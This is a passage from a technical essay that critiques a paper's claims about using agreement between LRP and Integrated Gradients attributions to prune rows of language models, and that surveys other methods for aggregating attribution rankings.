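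These comparisons are not fair, because the variants delete fewer rows. The eight-row example shows why. With two rows to prune, LRP picks C and H and IG picks B and H. The intersection is H alone, and each one-method set also has only one row. The paper gives no row counts for the variants, but other figures in it allow an estimate. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP's and IG's bottom 30% have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.49. The shared part is therefore

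2 · 30% · 0.49/(1 + 0.49) ≈ 20%

of all rows, which leaves about 10% that only LRP picks and 10% that only IG picks. The figures for Qwen3-8B are similar. The last column of each pair below shows what Consensus-2 does when it deletes about as many rows.

| Rows zeroed | Estimated share of all rows | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Consensus-2 at that share | Qwen3-8B | Consensus-2 at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
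| In both bottom 30%s | 20% | 10.7 | 30.0 | 20.9 | 69.1 |
| Only in LRP's | 10% | 28.0 | 16.2 | 63.1 | 28.8 |
| Only in IG's | 10% | 28.3 | 16.2 | 41.7 | 28.8 |

On both models, deleting the disputed rows is worse than deleting a set of the same size chosen by Consensus-2. LeRF deletion therefore provides little support for the claim about disagreement.

The claim also has little support from most-relevant-first (MoRF) deletion. Zeroing the rows that only LRP ranks in its top 30% raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity to 3.3 million, compared with 1.5 million for Consensus-2. But deleting only Consensus-2's top 5% also raises perplexity to 3.3 million, and the model is ruined at either level. On Qwen3-8B, deleting Consensus-2's top 10% gives a perplexity of 171 million, compared with 59 million for LRP's exclusive rows.

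The intersection's result looks far better, perhaps implausibly so. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact, so zeroing about 275,000 rows would have barely raised it. Yet Consensus-2 raises perplexity to 12.6 by deleting only its lowest 5%, about 69,000 rows, and the paper's figures imply that the intersection contains all of them. At least 5.2% of all rows are in the bottom 10% of both rankings, so their average positions are also within the bottom 10%. Every row in Consensus-2's lowest 5% must therefore have an average position within the bottom 10%, which puts it within the bottom 20% of each ranking and so inside the intersection.

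Both results can be right only if deleting another 206,000 rows repaired nearly all the damage from deleting the first 69,000. LLaMA-3.2-3B shows that this is possible, but Consensus-2's perplexity on the 8B model rises steadily over this range. It seems more likely that the intersection mask contained far fewer rows than its description implies. Publishing the row counts would settle the question.

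Agreement between LRP and IG can't explain why Consensus-2 beats IG. About 66% of the rows that Consensus-2 deletes at 30% are in both methods' bottom 30%, which the researchers take as confirmation that agreement is the source of its advantage. But those rows also make up about 66% of IG's own selection, and of LRP's. Since all three selectors delete these rows, the difference between their perplexities of 66, 98 and 830 has to come from the remaining third of each selection.

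The rows selected by only one method may help explain that third. Zeroing only LRP's exclusive rows does about the same damage as zeroing only IG's (28.0 and 28.3), but when the shared rows are zeroed too, the figures rise to 830 for LRP and 98 for IG. The problem with LRP's exclusive rows therefore appears only when the shared rows are gone. Perhaps many of LRP's exclusive rows back up functions that the shared rows also serve, in which case no score that treats rows separately would reveal the problem.

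### Keeping a row if either method wants it

Even if the published intersection is unreliable, the idea behind it is sensible. One can apply it without deleting fewer rows by giving each row the better of its two ranks and deleting from the bottom of that list. In the eight-row example, the ranks become 1 for A, 2 for B and C, 3 for D, and so on down to 7 for H. Pruning three rows now removes F, G and H, whereas the averaged ranks left B, C and F tied.

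This rule handles the error that matters most in pruning, which is when one method wrongly ranks a vital row near the bottom. But if one method wrongly ranks a useless row near the top, the rule keeps it and another row is deleted instead. Averaging treats both kinds of error alike. Comparing the two rules at the same deletion rate would be a better test of agreement than the intersection in the audit.

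Some methods for combining heatmaps give less weight to parts where the heatmaps disagree, which would be harmful in pruning. Rieger and Hansen propose two combinations. One scales each heatmap to the same total and takes the mean. The other divides that mean by the standard deviation across methods, plus a constant, so that disputed parts of the image count for less. Suppose the constant is negligible and two methods give one row scores of 10 and 0 and another row scores of 2 and 1. The means are 5 and 1.5, and the standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, so the final scores are 1 and 3. The disputed row is therefore pruned first, although one method scored it 10 and the other row only 2. Discounting disputed pixels makes an explanation more cautious, but the same discount makes pruning less cautious because it removes rows that may be important.

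For heatmaps, both combinations worked well. Rieger and Hansen combined IG with four other gradient-based methods on five image classifiers. They removed image segments in order of relevance and scored each method by how quickly the classifier's output fell. The best single method differed between classifiers. The mean beat the best single method by up to 3.3 points on four classifiers and tied with it on the fifth. Single methods scored between 67 and 86. LRP was not among the methods they combined.

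Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, do combine LRP with IG, along with DeepLIFT, to explain predictions from tables of data. They average ranks rather than scores, partly because signed scores can cancel. If three methods give a feature v, v and −2v, the mean is zero, although every method considers the feature relevant. They therefore rank features by absolute score, give more weight to a method whose score for the feature is close to zero, and multiply the average rank by

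1 + 0.15 · (number of methods that disagree on the sign)

The penalty thus moves a feature with an average rank of 10 and one conflicting method to 11.5, closer to the unimportant end. Like dividing by the standard deviation, this would prune rows with conflicting scores sooner. But a row with a strong positive score from LRP and a strong negative one from IG probably has a large effect of some kind, so for pruning the adjustment should move such rows towards the important end.

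When they perturbed each input slightly and recomputed the rankings, the combined ranking was less stable than that of the most stable method and more stable than that of the least stable. Consensus-2 also falls between its two methods. Its ranking from 8 passages has a correlation of 0.945 with its ranking from 128, compared with 0.913 for LRP and 0.965 for IG. Averaging improved Consensus-2's choice of rows on that model but did not make its ranking more stable than IG's.

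### Choosing the weights

All these combinations fix the weights in advance. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose them separately for each prediction. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Within those limits, the method looks for the combination that does best on a chosen measure of quality. One such measure is infidelity, the average of

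(sum of the removed features' scores − change in output)²

over many random removals. Because this is a quadratic function of the weights, standard software can find the best combination. Decker and colleagues extend the identity behind Rieger and Hansen's theorem to unequal weights and to a whole class of such measures. They also prove that weights estimated from m random removals come close to the best possible ones, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

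In their experiments on five image models, the plain mean of all the methods was less stable than at least one single method on four of the models. Stability here means how little the heatmaps change when noise is added to the image. A weighted mean was more stable than every single method on all five models, but its weights had been chosen to maximise stability. In the audit, the most stable selectors were also among the worst. For pruning, infidelity would be a better target than stability because it compares scores with the effects of removal.

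With only two rankings to combine, an even simpler approach is available. Replace the equal average with

C(i) = w · LRP rank(i) + (1 − w) · IG rank(i)

and try w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value, delete the chosen percentage of rows and measure perplexity on text set aside for the purpose. That takes eleven short tests and no further attribution passes. Since w = 0 is IG and w = 1 is LRP, the winner can't do worse than either of them on that text. On LLaMA-3.2-3B at 10%, this check would almost certainly have ruled out the equal average. Eswar and colleagues tested only equal weights.

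Such tuning had mixed results in a search for cancer genes. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes, on breast cancer data mapped onto a network of protein interactions. They ranked the genes with several attribution methods and checked the ranks of four well-known cancer genes. A weighted average of the ranks from IG, plain gradients and LRP, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, moved BRCA1 from 900th under IG to 149th and TP53 to 5th, but moved the other two genes down slightly.

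They then tuned the weights with a grid search, which gave IG 0.69, plain gradients 0.31 and LRP zero. They suggest that LRP may have been redundant given IG. Tests on artificial graphs with a known answer also suggest this. For signals spread over several nodes, IG and LRP put almost identical shares of their attribution on the correct nodes (72% each in one test, and 78% and 77% in another), while plain gradients put far less there.

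On the real data, LRP was also much less accurate than IG, placing BRCA1 at the 50th percentile while IG placed it at the 92nd. When one method is noisier than the other and their errors are related, the best weight for the noisier method can be zero, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. Plain gradients were also much less accurate than IG, with BRCA1 at the 73rd percentile, but they may have received their weight because their errors were different from IG's. Four genes are too few to trust the exact weights. The result also doesn't carry over to language models, because LRP and IG are closely related in this network of linear layers and ReLUs, whereas softmax, normalisation and gated products make them differ more in a transformer.

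### Averaging over models

*The Attribution Impossibility* instead proposes averaging one method's scores over several models, because equally good models can rely on different features. This makes sense if the aim is to learn which features of the data matter, since the peculiarities of any single model should partly cancel.

Averaging row scores across separately trained models would mix unrelated things. Training can assign the same function to different rows, so row 17 of a matrix in one model has no particular connection with row 17 in another. Even if one could match the rows, the average would show which rows are typically important in such models, while pruning requires knowing which are important in the model being pruned.

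Slightly altered copies of a single model avoid the matching problem, because row 17 is the same row in every copy. Decker and colleagues mention NoiseGrad, a 2022 method that averages gradients over copies whose weights have been randomly perturbed. One could rank rows by such an average, which should reduce the noise that comes from gradients changing sharply near the trained weights. It would not correct an error that a method makes on every copy, such as the half rule's lower scores for gate and up rows. For those errors, a second method with different rules is more promising than a second set of weights.
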